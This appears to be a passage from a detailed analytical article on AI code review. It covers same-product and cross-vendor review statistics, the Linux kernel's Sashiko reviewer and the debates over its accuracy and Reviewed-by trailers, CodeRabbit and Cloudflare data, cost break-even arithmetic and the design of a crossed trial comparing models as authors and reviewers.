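The method identifies reviewers more reliably than authors, because the major review products post from their own accounts, whereas agents' signatures on patches are easier to lose. The figure of 45,269 is therefore a minimum. The 1.6% could be too high or too low, because the total of agent-written pull requests is also incomplete. The study counted only AI reviews, so people may have reviewed many of the same patches.

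### Who reviews whom

The share of same-product review depends heavily on which product wrote the patch:

| Product that wrote the patch | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by another product | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 | 95.7% |
| Amazon Q | 535 | 48 | 91.8% |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 | 76.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 | 54.1% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 | 0.5% |
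| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 | 0% |
| Google Jules | 0 | 478 | 0% |

These differences probably reflect how the products work more than a wish for a second opinion. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that same-product review may be part of an integrated workflow. Jules writes pull requests but did no reviewing, so any AI review of its patches had to come from another product. Ana's patch would most likely get a review from CodeRabbit, Copilot or Gemini Code Assist because Claude Code rarely appears as a reviewer in this data.

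The table counts products, not models, so a review by a different product may still use a model from the same vendor. The most common cross-product pairing was Copilot reviewing a patch by Codex, which made up 18,114 of 47,259 author–reviewer pairs (38%). Codex belongs to OpenAI, and Copilot can run OpenAI models, so OpenAI models may have both written and reviewed some of those patches. Public records rarely identify the model, so nobody can tell how many.

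### More comments on their own patches

Three of the four products with enough data wrote more comments, on average, on their own patches than on other products':

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, own product | Comments per pull request, other products | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 | 0.15 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 | 0.27 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

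For the first three, the averages are 58% to 65% higher, but they may be misleading because a few pull requests had very many comments. Otherwise, the higher averages would suggest the opposite of self-preference, since a reviewer that was lenient towards its own product should comment less.

Cliff's delta avoids this problem. Pick one pull request at random from each group and compare their numbers of comments. The measure is the size of the difference between two probabilities:

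```
delta = | P(own product's has more) − P(own product's has fewer) |
```

For Copilot, the two probabilities differ by 15 percentage points. By the usual convention, a delta below 0.147 is negligible and one up to 0.33 is small, so all four differences are small or negligible. The two groups of patches may also differ in size, programming language and project, any of which could affect the number of comments.

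Even a large difference would not show which reviewer caught more defects. Copilot's 2.35 comments could describe two real bugs or none. Nobody checked whether the comments were right or knew how many defects the patches contained, so precision and recall are unknown.

The study's data on comment types have the same limitation. CodeRabbit labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's patches as suggestions for restructuring code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. This may mean that Claude Code writes working but badly organised code, or only that people use the two agents on different projects.

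Cross-product reviews also started sooner, after a median of 1.2 minutes compared with 4.7 for same-product reviews. This is probably because Copilot wrote most of the same-product reviews and was slower to start (a median of 17.7 minutes).

### The kernel's AI reviewer

For the Linux kernel, there is an estimate of how many bugs an AI reviewer finds. On 17 March 2026, Roman Gushchin of Google announced Sashiko, a system that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others (Gushchin, 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*). Google pays for the computing, and the code belongs to the Linux Foundation.

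Sashiko has a model examine each patch from different angles in several stages. Its prompts are specific to the kernel, some of them to particular subsystems, and are based on a set that another developer, Chris Mason, started. The model reads the surrounding code as well as the changed lines. The findings go on a public website, and each subsystem can choose to have them emailed to the patch's author, the maintainers or the whole list. The public service runs Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but people who install Sashiko themselves can use another model, such as Claude.

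Gushchin estimated recall from the kernel's history. Developers who fix a bug usually add a `Fixes:` trailer naming the commit that introduced it, so Sashiko can be tested on that commit. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs identified this way. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000. Gushchin doubts that 100% is possible, because some bugs, such as tricky build failures and performance problems, are very hard to see by reading the code.

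The rate had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier. Gushchin credited better models, better prompts and changes to the review stages, and estimated in a later message that the multi-stage procedure alone had raised the rate by almost 10%.

The test included only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. Gushchin also didn't separate the faulty commits by who or what wrote them, so the result can't show whether Gemini is better at finding Claude's mistakes than its own.

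### How many of its findings are wrong?

Precision is much less certain. According to Sashiko's documentation, the false-positive rate is "well within 20% range", but that is based on a limited number of manually checked reviews. Gushchin wrote that Sashiko was rarely completely wrong but sometimes raised too many minor issues. The announcement included a request for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits" to test Sashiko on, in which any bug it reported would be a false alarm.

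Kernel developers' estimates of Sashiko's accuracy differ widely. In May, Krzysztof Kozlowski estimated that roughly 80–90% of its findings were false positives. Guenter Roeck, who handles patches for hardware-monitoring drivers, replied that 80–90% of the findings he had seen were correct, and that he trusted them significantly more than human reviews. Neither gave a count. Both could be roughly right about the reviews they had seen, because Sashiko may do better on some kinds of code than on others. Danilo Krummrich, for example, found its feedback very decent on C code but not quite as good on Rust code.

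People also measure the rate in different ways. Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was the share of reviews that contained a real bug, not the share of comments that were right. Suppose Sashiko makes three comments on each of ten patches, and six of the reviews contain exactly one correct comment while the other four contain none. The hit rate per review is 60%, but only six of the 30 comments, or 20%, are correct. Morton's figure is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate as high as the one Kozlowski reported.

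### Bugs that were already there

Morton wanted to require authors to respond to Sashiko's findings, according to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*. In the discussion of a patch series by Stoakes (2026), he suggested giving authors a day to look at the AI review and perhaps prepare a new version. Stoakes and others thought this would burden maintainers who already had too much to do.

One possible complaint was that Sashiko reported bugs the patch's author hadn't introduced. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Exelbierd (2026) tested this on 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches. A program sorted the findings using phrases such as "not introduced by this patch". About 72% concerned the patch itself, 12% concerned how it interacted with existing code, and 9% concerned problems that were already there. The program could not classify the rest.

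The 9% came from 19% of the reviews; the rest had no such findings. In those 19%, the findings made up 28% of the text on average and added about 19 lines for the author to read. A few reviews were mostly about other people's bugs. Exelbierd also found almost no cases of Sashiko reporting the same old bug to one author after another.

The real share of old bugs is probably higher. pm215 (2026), in *does this undercount "complains about existing problem" ?*, pointed out that the program recognised an old bug only if Sashiko had described it as old. Exelbierd accepted that other old bugs would not be counted. He had avoided using an LLM to judge the findings because doing so would have needed extensive checking. The analysis doesn't cover whether the findings were correct.

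A report of an old bug can be correct and useful to the project but still annoy the person who receives it. Theodore Ts'o, who maintains ext4, one of the kernel's file systems, reported that its developers had three complaints about Sashiko: it raised old problems, it sometimes raised problems they didn't care about, and its proposed solutions weren't as good as its findings. But it had also found problems that people very familiar with the code had missed, so the developers asked to have its reviews sent to their whole mailing list.

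### A Reviewed-by line from a program

Sashiko had begun sending a `Reviewed-by` trailer when it found nothing wrong with a patch. Reviewers in the kernel project use this trailer to state that a patch is an appropriate change with no serious problems remaining. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (2026) demanded on 16 May 2026 that this practice end. He argued that the rules describe a person's statement of opinion, which a tool can't make.

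Gushchin asked Roeck before turning the feature on in Roeck's area. It was meant to save maintainers from visiting the website to learn that a review had finished without findings. When someone objected, Roeck replied that he could find no rule against it and would ignore the objection in his own area until there was an official policy.

Konstantin Ryabitsev objected that a `Reviewed-by` line makes somebody responsible for the change, and that the kernel's tools send later messages about the code to the address on that line. Those messages are wasted if no developer reads them. Jani Nikula explained that parts of the graphics subsystem require at least two people to be involved in a patch, and that the `Reviewed-by` line is one way to record this. If a program could supply that line, a patch could appear to meet the requirement with only one person involved.

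Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the definition of `Reviewed-by`, admitted that nobody had been thinking about automated reviewers at the time. But he had certainly had human ones in mind, and extending the definition to programs seemed "a stretch". Greg Kroah-Hartman suggested stating that the review tool had reported no problems, with a link, in an ordinary sentence that the kernel's tools wouldn't pick up. Gushchin, who had already paused the trailers, agreed.

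### Should a review name its model?

Corbet suggested `Scanned-by` as an alternative label. This started a second argument, about what a record of an AI review should contain.

Nikula found Sashiko's questions pretty good but its approvals hard to assess. Human reviewers build up a track record, whereas the quality of a review signed "Sashiko" depends on the model and computing power behind it. A maintainer can check a reported bug, but can't tell how rigorous a review was "when the response is just 'LGTM'" ("looks good to me").

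Ts'o agreed, and compared this with the kernel's rule at the time that authors name their model. He suggested that a `Scanned-by` line could have the same fields, but pointed out that it wouldn't show the results of the scan. Geert Uytterhoeven replied that it would give little more information than the "Received" line that mail servers add to an email, and so didn't belong in the permanent history. Ts'o preferred a link to the review or to the discussion of it, where readers could see what Sashiko had found and why developers had or hadn't acted on it.

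Which model reviewed a patch matters most when the review finds nothing. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 patches have a serious bug and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. A reviewer that catches 30% of the bugs finds 60 and approves 940 patches, of which 140 (15%) are faulty. One that catches 53% finds 106 and approves 894, of which 94 (11%) are faulty. Sashiko's rates were roughly 30% at the start of 2026 and 53% in March, so its approval would have been somewhat better evidence in March that a patch had no serious bug.

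Some of that improvement came from the prompts and the review stages, so a useful record would need the version of Sashiko as well as the model's name. Results also vary from run to run, so even a complete record would show how well the reviewer usually performs, not how thorough one particular review was.

Others saw no need to record the model. Kroah-Hartman wrote that several subsystems had used AI reviewers for a while "with who-knows-what model behind the thing", and that only the results mattered. Kozlowski asked why the history should record an AI's scan when it doesn't record that older checking tools have run. Mauro Carvalho Chehab preferred to mention a tool only if its report had led to a change. Developers had already been doing this without a special trailer, and he counted 138 lines in commit messages that mentioned Sashiko and 13,140 that mentioned Smatch, an older tool that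 analyses C code.

The proposals differ in how much they would tell a later reader:

| Proposed record | Identifies the model? | Shows the result? |
|---|---|---|
| `AI-analysed-by: bot-X` | No | No |
| `Scanned-by`, with Ts'o's fields | Yes | No |
| `Reported-by: Gemini:Gemini-3.1-Pro` | Yes | Only that it found a problem |
| Link to the review | Only if the linked page does | Yes |
| Sentence about what changed because of the review | Only if the author adds it | The problem and the repair |

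The `Reported-by` line comes from a discussion in March, when Ts'o asked how to credit an AI reviewer whose concerns led him to write a patch. Levin suggested treating it like any other tool that reports bugs, and perhaps adding a link to the prompts. In that case, readers can judge the problem themselves, so they have less need to know which model found it.

Ts'o's position in May is compatible with his opposition in July to making authors name their models. His concern in July was about products with secret names, which doesn't apply to a public service that openly runs Gemini 3.1 Pro.

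### How often developers act on AI comments

A review improves a patch only if someone acts on it. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined developers' replies to 31,073 CodeRabbit comments in 239 projects. They sorted 297 replies by hand and used GPT-5.1 for the rest, after checking that its labels mostly matched their own. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

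A rejected comment isn't necessarily a false alarm, as the reasons show when each is expressed as a share of all 31,073 comments:

| Developer's response | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 36.4% |
| Discussed with colleagues | 7.3% |
| Rejected: the problem wasn't real | 24.4% |
| Rejected: the developer had chosen the weaker solution deliberately | 13.3% |
| Rejected: personal preference | 10.3% |
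| Rejected: outside the scope of the patch | 5.7% |
| Rejected: already dealt with | 2.6% |

Developers dismissed about a quarter of the comments as wrong and almost as many because they preferred their own approach. In one case, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling to a function, and the developer replied that the project was still a prototype and wasn't meant to have any. In another, it flagged a program that might keep loading pages forever, and the developer explained that the server controlled when loading stopped.

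CodeRabbit commented about three times as often on whether code worked as on how easy it would be to maintain. Developers rejected both kinds of comment about equally often, but they more often called a comment invalid when it was about whether the code worked (35.8%) than when it was about maintenance (25.1%).

These percentages apply only to comments that received a reply, which were 9% of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit made in these projects. Developers may accept a comment by fixing the code or reject it by ignoring it, without replying in either case, so the acceptance rate across all comments could in principle be anywhere from 3% to 94%.

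The share of comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. CodeRabbit changed its underlying models during that time, but Lin and colleagues report the trend by month, not by model. Their results therefore can't show which model wrote the more useful comments, or whether that model came from a different vendor than the one that wrote the patch.

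### Several vendors' models in one system

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet company's system, which runs models from three vendors. When an engineer proposes a change, up to seven AI reviewers examine different aspects of it, such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent then removes duplicates, drops findings it classifies as wrong or trivial, and posts a single comment.

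Cloudflare assigns models by the difficulty of the job. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 coordinate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex look for faults in the code, and the cheaper Kimi K2.5 reads the documentation. The post doesn't mention choosing a reviewer based on which model wrote the patch, or having two vendors' models check the same thing and comparing their answers. If Opus 4.7 is overloaded, the system switches to Opus 4.6 rather than another vendor's model. Engineers can also turn off a whole vendor during an outage. Cloudflare therefore uses several vendors for cost and reliability, and any benefit from their models missing different errors would be accidental.

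The prompts list what each reviewer should ignore, and Cloudflare considers this the most valuable part of writing them. The security reviewer, for example, must not report problems in unchanged code that the patch doesn't affect. This rule would spare authors some of the findings Exelbierd counted, but it would also hide old bugs that kernel developers sometimes want to hear about.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes. A review cost $1.19 on average and took a median of 3 minutes 39 seconds. The reviews contained about 1.2 findings each, which Cloudflare says is deliberately low.

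Cloudflare writes that the system flags real bugs with "impressive accuracy", but gives no figure for precision or recall. It is proudest that engineers overrode the system on only 288 changes (0.6%). That number is a poor measure of false alarms. The system approves a change despite a single warning and blocks it only for serious problems, so engineers can ignore most wrong findings without overriding anything.

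Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. According to the post, the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in the post's table, 6,460 of the code-quality reviewer's 74,898 findings are critical, which is 8.6%. The table's rows add up to 145,207 findings, about 14,000 fewer than the stated total of 159,103. These discrepancies make the counts a poor basis for comparing the reviewers, but they don't affect the account of how Cloudflare assigns its models.

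## Does independent review depend on disclosure, and when is it worth the cost?

A project can get cross-vendor review without knowing which model wrote a patch. If it sends every patch to both a Claude model and a GPT model, at least one reviewer comes from a different vendor than the model that wrote the patch. That holds for Ana's patch even if she never mentions Opus 5.5, and it would hold for a patch by GPT or Gemini. If Claude wrote half of a patch and GPT the other half, each half gets a reviewer from the other vendor. The project may still want labels for other purposes, such as tracing a fault.

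The drawback is that every patch gets two reviews, and somebody has to read both. A project could instead use labels to pick one reviewer for each patch, or run one strong reviewer on everything and put the saved effort into tests and human reading.

### Choosing the reviewer from the label

If contributors name their model in a trailer, a program can read it and send the patch to a reviewer from another vendor. This requires only one review per patch, but it works only if the labels are true. The project also needs a rule for patches that have no label, or a label such as "Copilot" that doesn't identify the model's vendor. A contributor who learned that one reviewer was more lenient could name a model that would send the patch to that reviewer.

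Even with perfect labels, the program could pick the worse reviewer. In this invented example, each cell shows the share of defects that a reviewer finds:

| Author of the patch | Claude reviewer | GPT reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 50% | 65% |
| GPT | 55% | 60% |

Both reviewers do five percentage points worse on patches from their own vendor. If each vendor's models write half of the patches, always choosing the other vendor's reviewer finds 60% of the defects. Sending every patch to the GPT reviewer finds 62.5%, because it is ten points better on average. The label would improve the choice of reviewer only if the own-vendor penalty were larger than this difference in strength.

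Labels are therefore most useful to a company when its agents record the model automatically, two equally strong reviewers are available, and reviews are too expensive to run twice. A public project that takes patches from strangers meets few of these conditions.

### Running two vendors' reviewers on everything

A project that runs two reviewers on every patch only needs to know which models those reviewers use. It still has to check that the models differ, because two review products can run the same model under different names. But looking up or setting the models behind its own reviewers is much easier than checking which models hundreds of contributors used.

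The Linux kernel already has half of this arrangement, because Sashiko reviews patches whether or not they have a label. A second installation running another vendor's model could supply the other half. Gushchin reported in May that Sashiko used an average of 3.5 million tokens to review each patch, so Google's donation of computing matters.

According to its documentation, *Code Review*, Anthropic's paid service for reviewing GitHub pull requests reviews those from forks (contributors' own copies of the project) only when someone with write access asks. Outside contributors normally work from forks, so a maintainer who wanted every pull request reviewed would have to request each of those reviews by hand.

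A weak second reviewer can do more harm than good. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models judge 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog. Each pair had one correct design and one faulty one, and the models saw only one design at a time. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59% across all 12. A project that investigates every patch either reviewer flags has to investigate all of the weaker reviewer's false alarms.

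Mahmud also found little benefit from combining vendors. A majority vote among three models from different providers was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single model. However, a majority vote requires at least two models to agree, which is stricter than reading every model's findings, and the best model had little room for improvement.

Using reviewers from two vendors makes the most sense where a missed defect could be very expensive, as in a database or an operating system, and where someone has time to check the findings.

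### One strong reviewer, with more tests and human reading

A project that uses a single model as its reviewer doesn't need labels either, but its maintainers have to know which model reviews well. They also rely on tests and people to catch the errors that model consistently misses.

A team can try giving its first reviewer more effort before paying for a second. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stronger tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong. Raising Opus 5.5 from low to medium effort cut the wrong patches it accepted from 37 to 26, without any extra false alarms. That cost $0.41 for each additional wrong patch caught. High effort caught only one more than medium,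 at a cost of $2.30.

Running the same model again may add less. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, none of the verdicts changed. In Mahmud's experiment, three models each judged the same designs five times, and 93% to 94% of the designs got five identical answers. Gushchin, however, wrote that running the same review several times and combining the results meaningfully improves quality. The results may differ because Sashiko lists problems, so another run can add a bug to the list, while a reviewer that only accepts or rejects has nothing to add once it has rejected a patch.

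A different model from the same vendor is another cheap option. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 and Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected 27. Both rejected 22 of the same patches, so together they caught 34. Adding Haiku's review to Opus's therefore caught five more wrong patches, and cost less than a cent per review in fees. Anyone who credits a second vendor with extra catches should first check whether a cheaper model from the first vendor would have made them.

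None of these settings reliably blocked wrong patches. Even the best one accepted 25 of the 55. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because an AI coder judged that for 32 of the 55, the bug report didn't require the behaviour that the failing test checked. When Shen and colleagues left out those 32 patches, they could no longer show that high effort beat low effort for any of the models.

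Tests can catch errors that both the author and a model reviewer would miss. A test that restores files with randomly generated names, using every character the system allows, would expose the carriage-return bug in Ana's patch even if nobody had thought of carriage returns. Letting Opus choose the test cases would be riskier, because the test-generation research cited in *The Specification as Quality Gate* also found that models' test suites mirrored the models' own errors.

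This arrangement suits a small project with little time for reviewing, especially if it already has good tests.

### What a second reviewer costs

Published review costs range from less than a cent to $25:

| Review | Cost per review |
|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, one prompt to Haiku 4.5 | $0.003 |
| Kumar and colleagues, one prompt to Sonnet 4.6 | $0.01 |
| Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 at medium effort, with tools | $0.09 |
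| Cloudflare, small changes with two agents | $0.20 |
| Cloudflare, average of all reviews | $1.19 |
| Anthropic's Code Review, average | $15 to $25 |

These prices cover quite different amounts of work. Kumar and colleagues gave the model only the changed lines, while Anthropic's service runs several agents over the whole codebase and then checks their findings. Authors also revise their patches, and Cloudflare reviews each proposed change 2.7 times on average, which brings the cost per change to about $3.25. Anthropic warns that reviewing after every push multiplies the cost.

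For most of these services, though, the fee is smaller than the cost of checking the findings. Suppose that:

- 100 patches contain 20 defects, and the first reviewer finds eight of them.
- A second reviewer adds three real defects and 40 false alarms.
- A maintainer takes ten minutes to check each new finding, and an hour of the maintainer's time is worth $100. Findings that repeat the first reviewer's take no time.
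- The second reviewer charges Cloudflare's average of $1.19 per review, or $119 for all 100 patches.

The maintainer has 43 findings to check, which takes 430 minutes, or about 143 minutes for each extra defect. The second reviewer pays for itself if catching a defect before the merge saves at least this much:

```
break-even = (review fees + cost of checking) / extra defects found
           = ($119 + $717) / 3
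           = $279
```

Now suppose that a more precise reviewer finds the same three defects but raises only six false alarms:

| | 40 false alarms | 6 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New findings to check | 43 | 9 |
| Maintainer time | 7 h 10 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Maintainer time per extra defect | 2 h 23 min | 30 min |
| Break-even at $0.09 per review | $242 | $53 |
| Break-even at $1.19 per review | $279 | $90 |
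| Break-even at $20 per review | $906 | $717 |

At $1.19 per review, greater precision lowers the defect cost at which review breaks even by two-thirds, while making the imprecise reviewer almost free lowers it by only 13%. At $20 per review, the fee matters most, and even the precise reviewer saves money only when defects are fairly costly.

Catching a defect early saves the cost of diagnosing and repairing it later, plus the cost of any damage to users, minus the cost of fixing it now. For a misspelled error message, the saving would be far less than $279. A bug that takes a developer a full day to trace would cost more than that, even without any data loss.

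Both false-alarm counts are plausible. If the 20 defects are in 20 different patches, 80 patches have none. At the rates at which the models Mahmud tested rejected correct designs, GPT-4.1 mini would wrongly flag about 43 of those 80 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about four. A better prompt can also reduce false alarms. When Mahmud told the reviewing models to trace the logic and write their reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mainly because it rejected fewer correct designs.

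A reviewer's overall precision overstates its value as a second reviewer. Suppose the imprecise reviewer also finds five of the eight defects that the first reviewer found. Eight of its 48 findings are then correct, a precision of 17%. But the purpose of a second review is to find new defects, and only three of its 43 new findings are correct, or 7%.

The maintainer could instead spend those 430 minutes reading, for example, the ten riskiest patches for 43 minutes each. If that would find more than three of the 12 defects the first reviewer missed, the project is better off with one reviewer and more human reading.

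### A trial that a project could run

A project that wants to know whether it matters which vendor's model wrote a patch could run a crossed trial, in which two models write patches and both review all of them. Shakhabov (2026), in *Autonomous Code Review*, tried part of this with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model reviewed the other's patches for 12 old GitHub issues, and the model that wrote a patch could then revise it. In the 40 runs that finished, the review never changed whether a patch passed the hidden tests.

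That result is weak evidence about cross-vendor review. Only four of the 40 patches passed before review, and the author model had seen only the title for nine of the 12 issues, so the reviewer would often have had to fix a failing patch for a poorly described task. The reviewer also had no tools and only one turn. No model reviewed its own patches, so there was nothing to compare the cross-vendor reviews with.

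A better trial would go as follows:

1. Choose bug reports that clearly describe the required behaviour, and have Claude and GPT each write patches for them.
2. Collect the mistakes they make by accident. A developer confirms that each one is a real defect and places it in an otherwise correct patch of normal size, so that each patch has one known defect.
3. Add some correct patches by both models to measure false alarms.
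4. Have each model review every patch twice, in fresh sessions, with the same prompt and tools and without the author's name.
5. Set the effort levels so that both models cost about the same per review, since "high" means different things for different vendors.
6. Match the findings to the known defects, and have people check a random sample of the rest without knowing which model reported them.

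The defects should be the models' own mistakes because artificial ones can be too easy to catch. On the same 42 designs, the models Mahmud tested missed 28 of 504 real AI-written bugs but only 9 of 504 that a program had inserted. Patch size matters too. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the best model's F1 was 85% on inserted bugs and 7% on real pull requests, but the median length was also 5 lines for the former and 117 for the latter.

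The bug reports should also be too recent for the official fixes to be in the models' training data. For 38 of 67 official fixes, Opus 5.5 could reproduce every line that Shen and colleagues scored from the bug report alone. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fixes it could fully reproduce, and 27% for the other bugs. It may have been comparing patches with the fix it had memorized instead of checking whether they worked, although those bugs may also have been harder to review.

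To separate the effect of using a different model from the reviewer's strength, the project should compare all four combinations of author and reviewer:

```
own-model penalty = ½ × [(GPT on Claude's patches + Claude on GPT's patches)
                       − (Claude on its own patches + GPT on its own patches)]
```

With the invented detection rates from earlier, this is ½ × [(65 + 55) − (50 + 60)], or five percentage points. Each reviewer's rates are added once and subtracted once, so its general strength cancels out, as does the difficulty of each author's defects. Barkhordar and Thapa used the same idea when they added two models' self-preference together to cancel out the neutral judge's preferences. If the project tested only Claude's patches, GPT would look 15 points better, and the project might attribute all of that to the change of vendor.

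To decide whether to buy a second review, the project should compare one review by each model with two reviews by the stronger model. Comparing the mixed pair with the average of the two same-model pairs would favour mixing. If reviews miss a defect independently, with probability *a* for one model and *b* for the other, the mixed pair misses it with probability *ab*, and the same-model pairs miss it with an average probability of (*a*² + *b*²)/2. That average exceeds *ab* by (*a* − *b*)²/2, which is positive whenever *a* and *b* differ.

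For example, suppose that Claude misses each defect with probability 50% and GPT with probability 35%, and that misses in separate sessions are independent. Two Claude reviews miss 25% of the defects, two GPT reviews miss 12%, and one of each misses 17.5%. The mixed pair beats the average of the two same-model pairs (18.6%), but two GPT reviews are the best choice.

The number of defects needed depends on how often only one of the two reviewers finds a defect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a rough formula is:

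```
defects needed = 7.84 × share found by only one reviewer / (difference)²
```

In Song's main comparison, one model caught an error that the other missed in 50 of 150 cases, or a third. At that rate, detecting a ten-point own-model penalty takes about 260 defects, half from each author model. In Shen and colleagues' data, Opus and Haiku disagreed 22% of the time, and at that rate about 170 defects would be enough. Detecting a five-point penalty takes four times as many defects.

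Reviewing 260 faulty patches and 100 correct ones four times each would take 1,440 reviews and cost about $1,700 at Cloudflare's average price. The human work would cost much more. Confirming and placing the defects alone would take 130 hours if a developer needs half an hour for each. Only a large project or a group of projects could do this. A small project can instead count the real defects and false alarms that a second reviewer adds to its next 100 patches, and use those numbers in the break-even formula.
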